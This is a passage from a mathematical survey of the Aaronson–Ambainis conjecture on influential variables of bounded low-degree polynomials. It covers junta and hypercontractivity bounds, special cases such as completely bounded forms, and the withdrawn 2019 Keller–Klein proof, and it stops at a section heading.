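Decision trees give a polynomial bound even for functions with values between 0 and 1. If a tree of depth k computes a real-valued function exactly, with a number at each leaf, another theorem of O'Donnell and colleagues gives a variable of influence at least 4·Var/k². The extra factor of k appears because squared differences do not obey the triangle inequality. But a bounded polynomial of low degree may have no shallow tree that computes it exactly. The average of n bits has degree 1, yet a tree must read all n bits to compute it, because flipping any bit changes the value.

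A shallow tree that approximates the polynomial well on average would be enough, since the inequality also has a version for two functions, one computed by the tree and another close to the first. The obvious candidate is the tree of the greedy simulation, but we can show that it is shallow only if we already know that influential variables exist.

### Approximation by a function of few variables

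The first general bound came from a theorem that also predates the conjecture. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables. In *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*, Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006) proved that for every bounded polynomial p of degree d and every ε > 0, there is a junta whose mean squared distance from p is at most ε. The junta depends on at most 2^O(d)/ε² variables, regardless of n.

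The theorem and the Fourier formulas together give an influential variable. Suppose that Var(p) = ε, apply the theorem with ε/2, and let J be the set of variables of the junta. The function of these variables closest to p is the average of p over the remaining variables. Its mean squared distance from p is the sum of c(S)² over the sets S not contained in J, and this is at most ε/2. The non-empty sets inside J therefore account for at least ε/2 of the variance, so the influences of the variables in J add up to at least 4 · ε/2 = 2ε. Since J has at most 2^O(d)/ε² variables, at least one of them has influence at least ε³/2^O(d).

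Aaronson and Ambainis noted that this already limits quantum speedups. For fixed accuracy and failure rate, a classical algorithm can simulate T quantum queries on most inputs with 2^O(T) queries, by reading all the variables of the junta at once. For some problems with a promise, a quantum algorithm needs only a constant number of queries while a classical one needs a fixed power of the input length, so a bound on classical queries that depends only on T, even exponentially, is far from obvious.

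### Hypercontractivity and the exponential factor

The exponential factor in the junta theorem comes from hypercontractivity, a standard tool for low-degree polynomials on bits. The root mean square of a polynomial q, √E[q²], is never smaller than its average size E|q|, and it can be much larger if q is concentrated on a few inputs. Hypercontractivity limits the difference. If q has degree d, then

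√E[q²] ≤ e^d · E|q|,

and similarly E[q⁴] ≤ 9^d · (E[q²])².

The second inequality comes from adding noise, which means replacing q(x) with its average over noisy copies of x. In each copy, every bit keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise set by a new coin toss. This averaging smooths out peaks and multiplies each Fourier coefficient c(S) by ρ^|S|. Aline Bonami, Leonard Gross and William Beckner independently found that for ρ = 1/√3 the smoothed function has an average fourth power of at most (E[q²])². Undoing the noise multiplies each coefficient by at most (√3)^d, which becomes 9^d when raised to the fourth power. The loss is exponential because each additional degree adds another factor of √3.

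No proof can replace these factors with a power of d, because the root mean square of the product x₁x₂⋯x_d is 2^(d/2) times its average size. The product equals 1 on a fraction 2^(−d) of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, so its average size is 2^(−d) and its root mean square is 2^(−d/2). For d = 20, the ratio is 1,024.

In the proof of the junta theorem, J consists of all variables whose influence exceeds some threshold τ. The total influence is at most d, so J has at most d/τ members. Dinur and colleagues then prove by contradiction that the other variables together contribute little to p. If many variables of tiny influence contributed a lot, p would take values outside its allowed range.

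For degree 1 this is a familiar fact about sums. If many small, independent terms add up to a quantity of variance 1, the sum is roughly normally distributed, so it exceeds any fixed bound on some inputs. For higher degrees, the proof first fixes most of the bits at random. Many products then have exactly one free variable left and become linear terms. Products with more free variables could still cancel the linear part, so the proof adds noise at a randomly chosen rate ρ. The noise shrinks products of different lengths by different powers of ρ, so the cancellation cannot occur at every rate.

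The degree-1 fact applies only if every linear coefficient is small after the fixing. Each coefficient is a polynomial of degree below d in the fixed bits. Its mean square is at most the influence of its variable, but its square can be much larger for some choices of the fixed bits. Hypercontractivity justifies ignoring only values more than (2e)^d times the typical size. The influence threshold must therefore be about ε²/C^d for some constant C, so the size of J may be exponential in d.

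The same paper shows with an example why boundedness is hard to use. For every odd degree d, it gives polynomials in n bits whose variance stays above a fixed constant while every influence tends to 0 as n grows. These polynomials are not bounded, but they leave the interval from −1 to 1 on at most a fraction e^(−cd²) of the inputs, for some constant c > 0. The conjecture would therefore be false for polynomials that are bounded only on nearly all inputs. Any proof has to use boundedness on extremely rare inputs, which barely affect averages such as E[q²] and E[q⁴].

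### Sums of absolute influences

Other work gave bounds that are polynomial in the degree, but for a different quantity, the sum of the variables' absolute influences. The absolute influence of variable i, Aᵢ = E|p(x) − p(x⁽ⁱ⁾)|, is the unsquared influence from the first version of the conjecture. Bačkurs and Bavarian bounded the sum in 2014. Aaronson and Ambainis quote their bound as O(d³ log d), but Filmus, Hatami and colleagues give it as O(d³) in *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions* (2014). They improve it to d², and to O(d log d) for homogeneous polynomials, in which all products of signs have the same length.

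The slope argument for sensitive blocks gives nearly the same result. At an input x, take all the bits whose flip would raise p, and flip each with probability t. The slope of the expected value of p at t = 0 is the sum of the increases from the individual flips, so by Markov's inequality this sum is at most d². The same argument bounds the sum of the decreases by d², so the sizes of all the changes at any input add up to at most 2d², a fact that Turturean also uses. Unlike the bound on block sensitivity, this one does not require p to be Boolean-valued.

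With hypercontractivity, a bound on the sum does lead to one influential variable, but again at an exponential cost. Let M be the largest influence. Since the total influence is at least 4·Var(p),

4·Var(p) ≤ Inf₁(p) + … + Infₙ(p) ≤ √M · (√Inf₁(p) + … + √Infₙ(p)).

Each √Infᵢ(p) is the root mean square of the change caused by bit i. That change is a polynomial of degree at most d, so its root mean square is at most e^d·Aᵢ, and the sum in brackets is at most e^d·d². Therefore M ≥ 16·Var(p)²/(d⁴e^(2d)). All the factors are polynomial except the e^d, which comes from converting an average size into a root mean square.

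Defant, Mastyło and Pérez (2017), in *On the Fourier spectrum of functions on Boolean cubes*, start from the same inequality and bound the sum of square roots with estimates for Fourier coefficients. Their bound is Var²/(d⁴e^(4d)) for polynomials with values from −1 to 1, which becomes 16·Var(p)²/(d⁴e^(4d)) for values from 0 to 1. O'Donnell and Yu Zhao had rederived an exponential bound in 2016 by decoupling, which splits the variables into separate groups. The table compares these guarantees with Turturean's for a polynomial of variance 1/4.

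| Degree | Defant and colleagues | Calculation above, with e^(2d) | Turturean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10⁻²² | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |

At small degrees the exponential bounds are stronger than the 2026 theorem, because the theorem's constant is small. By degree 20, which corresponds to a quantum algorithm with ten queries, the exponential bounds are weaker by at least ten orders of magnitude.

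### Why a bound on the sum is not enough

Like the bound on the total influence, a bound on the sum of the absolute influences does not force any variable to have a large influence. Together with the variance, it does guarantee that flipping some bit of some input changes p by at least 4·Var(p)/d², because the total influence is at most the largest such change multiplied by the sum of the absolute influences. For degree 10 and variance 1/4, this is 0.01. But the change might occur on only a tiny fraction of inputs, and the influence of that bit would then be tiny too.

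A larger version of the selection function shows how this can happen. Let k address bits select one of 2^k data bits, and let the output be the selected bit. The degree is k + 1 and the variance is 1/4. A data bit matters only when the address selects it, so its influence is 2^(−k). For k = 20 there are more than a million data bits, each with influence of about one in a million, and their influences add up to 1. This total is compatible with every bound above and equals 4·Var(p), the minimum the variance requires. These sums don't rule out a bounded polynomial in which every variable has as little influence as a data bit.

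In this example, each address bit has influence 1/2, because flipping it selects a different data bit, which has a different value half the time. The tree rarely reads any particular data bit, so the data bits together contribute only 2^(−k) to the right-hand side of the OSSS inequality, and the address bits must be influential enough to contribute the rest. A general bounded polynomial doesn't come with a tree, so there are no probabilities δᵢ to give rarely used variables a small weight. Turturean's proof obtains a large absolute influence in another way and uses the bound on the sum only at the end, to convert this into a large squared influence.

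## Which special cases were proved before the general one?

Between 2012 and 2026, several researchers proved the conjecture for restricted classes of polynomials, with bounds polynomial in the degree. One of the simplest classes is the symmetric polynomials, whose value depends only on how many bits are 1. Escudero Gutiérrez (2023) lists this class among the known cases in *Influences of Fourier Completely Bounded Polynomials and Classical Simulation of Quantum Algorithms*, and the slope argument from the previous section proves the conjecture for it.

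By that argument, the increases from flipping single bits of an input add up to at most d², and so do the decreases. In a symmetric polynomial, flipping any 0 of a given input has the same effect, and so does flipping any 1. Going from k to k + 1 ones therefore changes the value by at most d²/(n − k) and also by at most d²/(k + 1), and the smaller of these bounds is at most 2d²/n. The number of 1s in a random input has variance n/4, so Var(p) is at most (2d²/n)² · n/4 = d⁴/n, and n is therefore at most d⁴/Var(p). The n variables have equal influences that add up to at least 4·Var(p), so each influence is at least 4·Var(p)²/d⁴.

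All variables are equally influential, so this proof only has to show that there are few of them, rather than identify an influential one.

### Coefficients of equal size

Montanaro (2012) proved the conjecture for another class in which all influences are equal, in *Some applications of hypercontractive inequalities in quantum information theory*. Like most of the work in this section, his paper uses inputs of ±1, lets the polynomial take values from −1 to 1, and defines influence with a factor of 1/2 inside the square. The influence of a variable is then the sum of c(S)² over the sets S that contain it.

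A multilinear form has k blocks of n variables, and each term is a product of k variables, one from each block. Montanaro's theorem covers forms with values between −1 and 1 in which all nᵏ coefficients are α or −α. The variance is nᵏα², and each variable appears in nᵏ⁻¹ terms, so its influence is Var/n. For the conjecture to hold for these forms, n must therefore be small whenever the variance is large.

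With two blocks, x and y, we can choose the signs in y at random. The multiplier of each xᵢ is then a sum of n terms, each ±α, and typically has size about α√n. If each xᵢ is chosen to match the sign of its multiplier, all n contributions are positive and the form reaches about αn^(3/2). Since the form's values cannot exceed 1, α²n³ = n·Var is at most a constant, and each influence is at least a constant times Var².

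With k blocks, the multipliers are polynomials of degree k − 1 in random signs. Their average size can be smaller than their root mean square by a factor of up to 2^((k−1)/2), so this argument gives a bound of only Var²/2^(k−1). The same loss in converting between the two averages made the general bounds exponential.

Montanaro avoided most of it with the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality. For a multilinear form f with coefficients c,

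(sum of |c|^q)^(1/q) ≤ C_k · max |f|, where q = 2k/(k + 1).

The constant C_k depends on k but not on n. The inequality would be trivial with exponent 2 in place of q, because the sum of the squared coefficients is the mean square of f. A smaller exponent gives small coefficients more weight and makes the inequality stronger. For two blocks, q is 4/3, and no smaller exponent allows a bound independent of n.

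If all nᵏ coefficients have size α and |f| is at most 1, the inequality becomes αn^((k+1)/2) ≤ C_k. Squaring it gives n·Var ≤ C_k², so every influence is at least Var²/C_k². Henri Bohnenblust and Einar Hille proved the inequality in 1931 while working on the convergence of Dirichlet series. Their constant grew exponentially in k, but later authors reduced the growth to a power of k. Montanaro gave a short proof with C_k of order k^1.45, so every influence is at least of order Var²/k³.

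His proof repeatedly halves the number of blocks. It arranges the coefficients in a matrix, with a row for each choice of variables from the first half of the blocks and a column for each choice from the second half. The sum over all coefficients is then at most a combination of the root sums of squares of the rows and columns, each of which is the root mean square of a form with k/2 blocks. Hypercontractivity bounds this root mean square by a constant factor times an average of the power 2k/(k + 2). Since that exponent is close to 2 for large k, the factor is only about e, for instance 2.73 for k = 20. The log₂ k halvings together contribute a factor of about e^(log₂ k), which is k^1.44.

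Montanaro also reports an extension by Ambainis to forms in which some coefficients are zero, provided that at least n^Ω(k) of them are not.

### From forms to general polynomials

For polynomials without blocks, the best known constant was for a long time subexponential in the degree d. In 2017 Defant, Mastyło and Pérez proved a bound that grows roughly like the exponential of √(d log d), which gave an equally weak version of the conjecture for coefficients of equal size. Polynomial bounds were not proved until September 2026, two months before the general proof. Ivanisvili (2026), in *Polynomial Growth of Bohnenblust–Hille Constants on the Hamming Cube*, proved that some fixed power of the degree suffices. Slote, Tseng and Volberg (2026), in *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube*, gave the explicit exponent 2.943. They colour each variable red or blue at random, which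 splits every product into a red part and a blue part. These parts replace the two halves of the blocks, and hypercontractivity again controls the rows and columns of the resulting matrix.

We can repeat Montanaro's calculation for the simplest such polynomials, in which every product of exactly d variables has the coefficient α or −α. There are at least (n/d)^d products, so the inequality gives (n/d)·Var ≤ B², where B is the new constant. Each variable appears in a fraction d/n of the products, so its influence is Var·d/n, which is at least Var²/B². With B of order d^2.943, this lower bound is of order Var²/d^5.9, close to the Var^(5/2)/d⁶ that Turturean later proved for all bounded polynomials. According to Turturean, Ivanisvili's application to the conjecture allows the size of the coefficients to depend on the number of variables in the product.

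If the coefficients vary freely, the inequality gives much weaker bounds on influences. It still guarantees one large coefficient, but only of size Var^((d+1)/2)/B^d, which is exponentially small in d even though B is polynomial. No argument that relies on a single coefficient can do much better, as the selection function from the previous section illustrates. With bits written as ±1, the version with k address bits has 4ᵏ non-zero coefficients, all of size 2^(−k). Each address bit has influence 1/2 because it appears in half of the terms, and the squares of their coefficients sum to 1/2. A proof of the conjecture from the coefficients would have to show that the squares of many small ones add up on the same variable.

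### Polynomials with matrix inputs

Another way to exclude difficult cases is to strengthen the boundedness condition. Bansal, Sinha and de Wolf (2022) did this in *Influence in Completely Bounded Block-multilinear Forms and Classical Simulation of Quantum Algorithms* for block-multilinear forms of degree d. Such a form has d blocks of variables, and each term contains at most one variable from each block.

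A form is completely bounded if replacing its variables with matrices always gives a matrix that never lengthens a vector. The replacements can be any square matrices of the same size that never lengthen a vector, and the matrices in each term are multiplied in the order of the blocks before the terms are added. The numbers 1 and −1 are matrices of size one, so every completely bounded form has values between −1 and 1 when its variables are 1 or −1. However, not every form with values in that range is completely bounded.

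A variant of the selection function shows the difference. Let d pairs of signs encode an address, where each pair gives one digit depending on whether its signs agree. The form is a sum over all 2^d addresses. Each address contributes its data variable times d factors, one for each pair. Each factor is (s + t)/2 or (s − t)/2, where s and t are the signs in the pair. On ordinary inputs, exactly one address has all its factors non-zero, so the form equals 1 or −1. Matrix inputs can also be complex numbers of absolute value 1. If s = 1 and t = i in every pair, each factor has absolute value 1/√2, so every address makes a contribution of absolute value 2^(−d/2). Suitable complex numbers for the data variables make all the contributions positive, so they total 2^(d/2). For d = 20 this is 1,024, so the form is far from completely bounded.

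Bansal and colleagues proved that in every completely bounded block-multilinear form of degree d, some variable has influence at least Var²/(e(d + 1)⁴). When every term contains one variable from each block, the form is homogeneous and the bound improves to Var²/(e(d + 1)).

The proof of the homogeneous case resembles the argument for two blocks. It writes the form as a sum of the variables of the first block, each with a multiplier that depends on the other blocks. It then fills those other blocks with very large random unitary matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. With random signs, the multipliers could have rare, high peaks. Large random matrices do not commute, and most of the terms that cause such peaks disappear. Free probability, the theory of such matrices, shows that a multiplier lengthens no vector by more than √(e(d + 1)) times the root mean square. The proof can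 therefore choose the matrices in the first block so that the multipliers reinforce each other, as the signs xᵢ did before. It follows that

√Inf₁ + … + √Infₙ ≤ √(e(d + 1))

for the n variables of the first block. These influences add up to Var, so the largest is at least Var²/(e(d + 1)), by the same calculation that gave an exponential bound for general polynomials. For the selection form above, the sum of the square roots is 2^(d/2). This inequality therefore fails for forms that are merely bounded on signs.

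Escudero Gutiérrez replaced the random matrices with explicit finite ones and obtained a lower bound on the largest influence of (Var/d)² in general and Var² for homogeneous forms. For d = 10 and Var = 1, the general bound rises from 0.000025 to 0.01. The homogeneous bound is the best possible, since a product of d variables, one from each block, has variance 1 and no influence above 1. In September 2026, Escudero Gutiérrez, Saucedo and Palazuelos found the best constant for non-homogeneous forms too, showing in *Optimal inequalities for completely bounded polynomials* that the square roots of all the influences add up to at most d.

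### Why this did not cover all quantum algorithms

Completely bounded forms arise naturally from quantum algorithms. Suppose an algorithm queries d different strings in turn, each only once. Its final amplitude is given by a product of matrices that alternates between fixed operations and queries, where each query is a diagonal matrix with the signs of one string on its diagonal. If we replace those signs with matrices that never lengthen a vector, the query still never lengthens a vector, and neither does the whole product. The amplitude is therefore a completely bounded block-multilinear form, so the theorem of Bansal and colleagues applies.

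This class includes k-fold Forrelation. In its simplest version, the task is to determine how strongly one string correlates with the Fourier transform of another. For fixed k, a quantum algorithm solves certain variants with a constant number of queries, while a classical algorithm needs about n^(1−1/k). But on most inputs, a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability with few queries.

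Srinivasan Arunachalam, Jop Briët and Carlos Palazuelos showed in 2019 that quantum query algorithms correspond to completely bounded forms. For each algorithm that makes T queries to a string z, there is a completely bounded homogeneous form F with 2T blocks. Inserting z, followed by a fixed 1, into every block of F gives the probability of accepting minus the probability of rejecting. Conversely, every such form comes from an algorithm with T queries. Since F is completely bounded, it has an influential variable if its variance is large, so one might expect the simulation conjecture to follow.

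But variance and influence are averages over all inputs of F, where the blocks are independent, while the algorithm uses only inputs whose blocks are equal. For a string of 10 bits and three queries, F has six blocks of 11 bits. Only 2¹⁰ of its 2⁶⁶ inputs have the required form, about one in 7 × 10¹⁶, so we can learn almost nothing about them from an average over all inputs.

A small example makes the problem concrete. Take three blocks of n variables and let

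F = (1/n) · (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) · z₁.

This form is completely bounded, because it is an average of n products of matrices that never lengthen a vector. If all three blocks are equal, each product xᵢyᵢ is 1 and F equals z₁, which has variance 1 and depends on only one bit. When the blocks are independent, F has variance only 1/n, and no variable has influence above 1/n. Conversely, the form x₁y₁ has variance 1 and two variables of influence 1 on independent blocks, but it is constant when the blocks are equal.

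The correspondence is enough for worst-case questions, because a classical algorithm that is correct on all inputs of F is also correct on those whose blocks are equal. But an algorithm that is correct on most inputs of F may fail on every input whose blocks are equal.

Escudero Gutiérrez therefore reformulated the correspondence for polynomials in a single string. Signs can be multiplied in any order, and the square of a sign is 1, so x₅x₂x₃x₅ = x₂x₃. Matrices usually lack these properties. The new condition therefore allows only matrices A₁, A₂, … and unit vectors u and v with a similar property. If we apply d of the matrices to v in succession and take the inner product with u, the result may depend only on which variables occur an odd number of times. A polynomial is Fourier completely bounded if no allowed choice gives it a value above 1. The polynomials of degree at most 2T with this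 property are exactly the outputs of quantum algorithms with T queries, so proving the conjecture for them alone would have settled the simulation conjecture.

Escudero Gutiérrez proved it for the homogeneous ones, in which every product has exactly d variables. Some variable then has influence at least Var², with no dependence on the degree. The proof constructs suitable matrices from the polynomial itself:

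1. Let M be the largest influence. Take one basis vector for each set of fewer than d variables, and an additional one, v, as the starting point. Let u be the basis vector of the empty set.
2. The matrix Aᵢ sends v to a combination of the sets S without i, where S runs over the products that contain i. The weight of each is c(S)/√M.
3. Applied to any other basis vector, Aᵢ removes i from the set, or gives zero if i is not in it.

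Applying the matrices of all d variables in S, in any order, turns v into c(S)/√M times the empty set. A sequence with a repeated variable gives zero, as it should, because such a product reduces to one with fewer than d variables, whose coefficient is zero. The squared length of Aᵢv is Infᵢ/M, which is at most 1, so the matrices are allowed. With these inputs, the polynomial equals the sum of c(S)²/√M, which is Var/√M. This cannot exceed 1, so M is at least Var².

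The construction fails when products of different lengths occur. Since x₁x₁x₂x₃ = x₂x₃, the first matrix A₁ would also have to prepare the coefficient of x₂x₃, which does not contain x₁. In Escudero Gutiérrez's example, A₁v contains all the coefficients. Keeping that vector's length at 1 then requires dividing by √Var instead of √M, and the influences no longer appear in the inequality. The acceptance probability of a typical quantum algorithm has terms of many lengths, so the theorem does not apply to it.

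Even the full result for quantum algorithms would have left the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture open, because bounded polynomials of degree 3 can violate the stronger condition by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Fixing most of the bits at random

The results so far apply only to certain kinds of polynomials. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True for Random Restrictions*, Bhattacharya (2024) allowed every bounded polynomial whose variance is not too small, but looked for an influential variable only after a random restriction had fixed most of the input. A random restriction leaves each variable free with some probability, called the survival rate, and sets every other variable by a coin toss.

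Let p have degree d ≥ 2 and variance at least 1/d, and let the survival rate be log(d)/(C₁d), where C₁ and C₂ are constants that work for all polynomials. The restricted polynomial then has a variable of influence at least Var(p)²/d^C₂ with probability at least

Var(p) · log(d)/(50C₁d).

This probability is small, but it shrinks only polynomially with the degree.

At this survival rate, a product of d variables keeps on average only log(d)/C₁ free variables, so the restricted polynomial behaves almost as if its degree were k = log d. The junta theorem of Dinur and colleagues, whose bound is exponential in the degree, then gives a junta with 2^O(k) variables, which is only polynomial in d.

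However, the restricted polynomial still has a few longer products. The theorem of Dinur and colleagues applies only if their total squared weight is below roughly e^(−k² log k), which for k = log d is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. The random restriction guarantees only that this weight is below a fixed power of 1/d. Lowering the survival rate further would remove more of the long products, but also so much variance that the restricted polynomial would be nearly constant.

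Bhattacharya closed this gap by using the restricted polynomial's degree, which is still at most d. The older proof requires a sum of many small terms to leave the allowed range. The chance that such a sum exceeds t standard deviations is about e^(−Kt²) for some constant K, which produces the k². The new proof divides the terms into many separate groups and requires only a moderate deviation in each. Changing bits within a single group then changes the value noticeably for many of the groups. These changes would add up to more than 6d², the most that disjoint changes to one input can produce in a bounded polynomial of degree d. This argument allows the longer products to have a squared weight of a fixed power of 1/d.

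Most restrictions are therefore close to a junta with polynomially many variables, and some of these also keep enough variance. Every non-constant product keeps a free variable with probability at least the survival rate, so the average variance after the restriction is at least Var(p)·log(d)/(C₁d). The remaining variance is then at least half this bound with probability at least half this bound. Since Var(p) ≥ 1/d, this probability exceeds the chance that the junta approximation fails. Some restriction therefore both keeps this much variance and is close to a junta, and one of that junta's variables must be influential.

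The influence of a variable on p is an average over restrictions, and different restrictions may have different influential variables. In the selection function, for example, fixing all the address bits raises the influence of the selected data bit from 2^(−k) to 1. The address bits are influential even without a restriction, but Bhattacharya's theorem does not rule out a polynomial in which every variable is influential only after rare restrictions. The greedy simulation also cannot use the theorem directly, because it would first have to read nearly the whole input to carry out the restriction.

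Bhattacharya suggested turning this theorem into a full proof of the conjecture by contradiction. One would take a supposed counterexample and modify it, for instance by adding noise, until most of its restrictions were also counterexamples, which the theorem rules out.

### Equivalent versions of the conjecture

Other researchers looked for a more convenient problem that would still imply the whole conjecture. Ryan O'Donnell and Yu Zhao found one in 2016 with decoupling, which replaces some occurrences of a variable by an independent copy. In one-block decoupling, each product of signs becomes a sum in which each of its variables in turn comes from a new block y, while the others come from a block z. For example, x₁x₂x₃ becomes

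y₁z₂z₃ + z₁y₂z₃ + z₁z₂y₃.

The conjecture holds for all bounded polynomials if and only if it holds for one-block decoupled ones.

We can check the main direction with facts from the previous section. Let p have values between 0 and 1, and let q be its decoupled version. Collecting the terms with yᵢ gives q = y₁g₁(z) + … + yₙgₙ(z), where gᵢ(z) is, up to sign, half the change in p when bit i of z flips. For fixed z, the largest absolute value of q is |g₁(z)| + … + |gₙ(z)|. The absolute values of the changes at any one input add up to at most 2d², so q lies between −d² and d², and q/d² lies between −1 and 1.

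A product of m variables in p becomes m products in q with the same coefficient, so the variance of q is at least that of p. The influence of yᵢ on q equals the influence of the i-th variable on p, and the influence of zᵢ is at most d − 1 times as large. An influential variable of q/d² therefore corresponds to an influential variable of p, with only polynomial losses.

The decoupled problem has a simpler boundedness condition. A sum q = y₁g₁(z) + … + yₙgₙ(z) lies between −1 and 1 exactly when the absolute values of the gᵢ(z) add up to at most 1 for every z. The selection function has this form, with z as the address, y as the data, and exactly one nonzero gᵢ(z). In general, the weight for a given z may be spread over many data variables. If every data variable receives little weight on average but q has high variance, the way the weight is spread must depend strongly on z. It then remains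 to show that some variable of z has a noticeable effect. O'Donnell and Zhao did not prove this with a polynomial bound.

Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, asked whether the conjecture depends on the input bits being fair coin tosses. They considered inputs whose bits are each independently 1 with a fixed probability r, and random n-bit inputs with exactly rn ones, rounded down. For every fixed r strictly between 0 and 1, both versions of the conjecture are equivalent to the original, provided that variance and influence are averages over the corresponding inputs. The same equivalences hold for the simulation conjecture.

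The case r = 1/4 of the equivalence has a short proof, which replaces each bit xᵢ of a bounded polynomial with a product uᵢvᵢ of two fair bits. This product is 1 with probability 1/4. The new polynomial has degree at most 2d, is still bounded, and has the same variance under fair bits as the old one had under biased bits. Flipping uᵢ can change the polynomial's value only when vᵢ = 1, so the influence of uᵢ is half the old influence of xᵢ. The original conjecture therefore implies the biased version, with different constants.

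For the simulation conjecture, the paper uses a bound on how much small random changes to the input affect an algorithm. If each bit changes with probability at most γ, whatever the original string was, the acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm with T queries changes on average by at most 4T√γ. The output of a deterministic classical algorithm with T queries changes by at most Tγ. Turning a string of independent bits into one with exactly rn ones typically requires about √n changes, so γ is about 1/√n when the positions are random. For large n, these changes usually have little effect on either algorithm. For n below a fixed power of T and the desired accuracy, the classical algorithm can read the whole string.

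When the number of 1s is fixed, it is not obvious that influential variables lead to a simulation. The analysis of the greedy algorithm relies on independent bits, but here every bit it reads changes the odds for the others. Girish and colleagues avoid this difficulty by converting the fixed-weight conjecture into the original one for uniform inputs, applying Aaronson and Ambainis's reduction there, and converting the resulting simulation back. Because of these equivalences, Turturean's proof of the uniform case also settled the biased and fixed-weight versions.

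## What happened to the proof announced in 2019?

On 9 November 2019, when polynomial bounds were known only for special cases of the conjecture, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted *Quantum speedups need structure*, announcing a proof for all bounded polynomials. They withdrew the paper on 2 December, after Paata Ivanisvili found that the argument given for one lemma did not prove the lemma.

Keller and Klein announced that every polynomial f of degree d with values between −1 and 1 has a variable whose influence is at least a fixed power of Var(f)/d. They worked out an explicit bound of order Var(f)²⁴/d³⁵. They also announced that a decision tree of depth about d¹⁸/ε¹¹ approximates f with error ε.

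These exponents are large. At degree 10 and the largest possible variance, ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed influence is 10⁻³⁵, while Turturean's theorem gives 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Even the exponential bound 1/(d⁴e^(2d)), which follows from hypercontractivity in this case, is better than 1/d³⁵ up to degree 64. For large enough d, however, a polynomial bound such as 1/d³⁵ is better than any exponential one.

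For quantum computing, the tree was the more useful of the two results. Aaronson said at the time that it would simulate an algorithm with T quantum queries using a number of classical queries that grows as T¹⁸. The greedy simulation, using only variables of influence 1/d³⁵, would have needed about T³⁶. Aaronson called the blowup "quite enormous" but expected later work to reduce it. Turturean's bound grows as T⁸.

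### A tree that reads coalitions

The greedy tree could be shown to be shallow only by assuming the conjecture. Keller and Klein tried to avoid this circularity with a tree that reads variables in groups. Aaronson summarised their construction in an update to his post.

The proof begins with a random restriction, which shrinks the high-degree part of the polynomial. The next step is to look for a small coalition in the restricted function, meaning a set of variables for which some assignment substantially shifts the function's mean. A coalition can have this power even if no member has much influence alone. In a majority vote of 10,001 bits, for example, each bit has an influence of about 0.008, but setting 200 of them to 1 raises the probability that the outcome is 1 from 50% to about 98%.

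The tree reads the whole coalition and then looks for another among the remaining variables. To show that it can stop after a few rounds, Keller and Klein used a version of block sensitivity for real-valued functions. The block sensitivity of f at an input x is the largest possible sum of the sizes of the changes in f when disjoint blocks of x's bits are each flipped separately. For a bounded polynomial, it is at most a constant times d².

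Reading a coalition reduces the remaining block sensitivity. Suppose the tree reads a block B of the input x, and flipping B would change f by η. Adding B to any family of disjoint blocks of unread bits gives a family of disjoint blocks for the original function, so the remaining block sensitivity is at most the old value minus η. If every round involves a change of at least η, there can be only O(d²/η) rounds. Total influence has the same role in the greedy simulation.

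A coalition may matter at some inputs but not others, so Keller and Klein tracked a norm (a kind of average) of the block sensitivities at all inputs. According to Aaronson, this norm can fall only O(d²) times before the function is nearly constant.

The search for coalitions moves to subfunctions on n/4 variables, then n/8 and so on, which gives a tree whose depth is polynomial in d, 1/ε and log n. The junta theorem of Dinur and colleagues then removes the log n. Averaging f over all variables outside the junta leaves a polynomial g that is close to f, still bounded, and still of degree at most d. Averaging also cannot raise any variable's influence, since it removes some Fourier coefficients and leaves the others unchanged. The polynomial g has at most 2^O(d)/ε² variables. This exponential size had made the direct use of the theorem too weak, but here only its logarithm, which is O(d +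 log(1/ε)), enters the depth.

### From the tree to an influential variable

*Quantum speedups need structure* ends by applying an OSSS-type decision-tree inequality. A short calculation shows how such an inequality works for a function that the tree only approximates, and where the large exponents come from.

Let t(x) be the output of a tree of depth D, with values between −1 and 1, and suppose that E[(f − t)²] is at most Var(f)/4. Then the covariance of f and t, E[f·t] − E[f]·E[t], is at least Var(f)/2.

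The chain of hybrids from the proof of the OSSS inequality, which ends at an input y independent of x, also works here. The tree outputs t(x) on the first hybrid, and f(y), the value of f on the last hybrid, is independent of t(x). The covariance is therefore the average of t(x) times the difference between the values of f on the first and last hybrids. Since |t(x)| ≤ 1, the covariance is at most the average absolute value of that difference.

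The tree reads bit i with probability δᵢ, and replacing that bit changes f on average by half its absolute influence Aᵢ. It follows that

Var(f)/2 ≤ ½ · (δ₁A₁ + … + δₙAₙ) ≤ ½ · D · max Aᵢ.

Some variable therefore has absolute influence at least Var(f)/D. Its ordinary influence is an average of squares, so that influence is at least of order Var(f)²/D². If ε is the mean squared error, we can set ε to Var(f)/4, which makes D of order d¹⁸/Var(f)¹¹. The influence is then at least of order Var(f)²⁴/d³⁶, within a factor of d of the announced bound. Most of the loss comes from squaring the tree's depth, which is already large.

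### Three weeks in public

Aaronson had planned to study the proof in detail before writing about it. With two small children at home, he had not managed this after a week, so he published his post in mid-November without doing so. The preprint was 19 pages long and looked clear to him. It covered all the earlier results he knew a proof would have to cover, and it used concepts he had expected, such as a real-valued form of block sensitivity. He wrote that he expected the result to hold up and congratulated the two mathematicians.

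On 20 November he worked through the whole paper, taking some facts about noise operators and hypercontractivity on faith. He said he had a reasonable but imperfect understanding of it, and added, "It's great!"

Keller and Klein withdrew the preprint twelve days later. In the withdrawal notice on *Quantum speedups need structure*, they wrote that "Lemma 5.3 does not prove the assertion it claims to prove" and that this invalidates the whole argument. They thanked Ivanisvili for pointing out the flaw and apologised to the community. Ivanisvili went on to prove the Bohnenblust–Hille bound of September 2026. On the day of the withdrawal, Aaronson (2019) wrote in *Archive for December, 2019* that he was somewhat embarrassed to have missed the error, though slightly less so because most experts in discrete Fourier analysis had missed it too. He also reported that Keller and Klein were working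 on a repair.

### The faulty lemma

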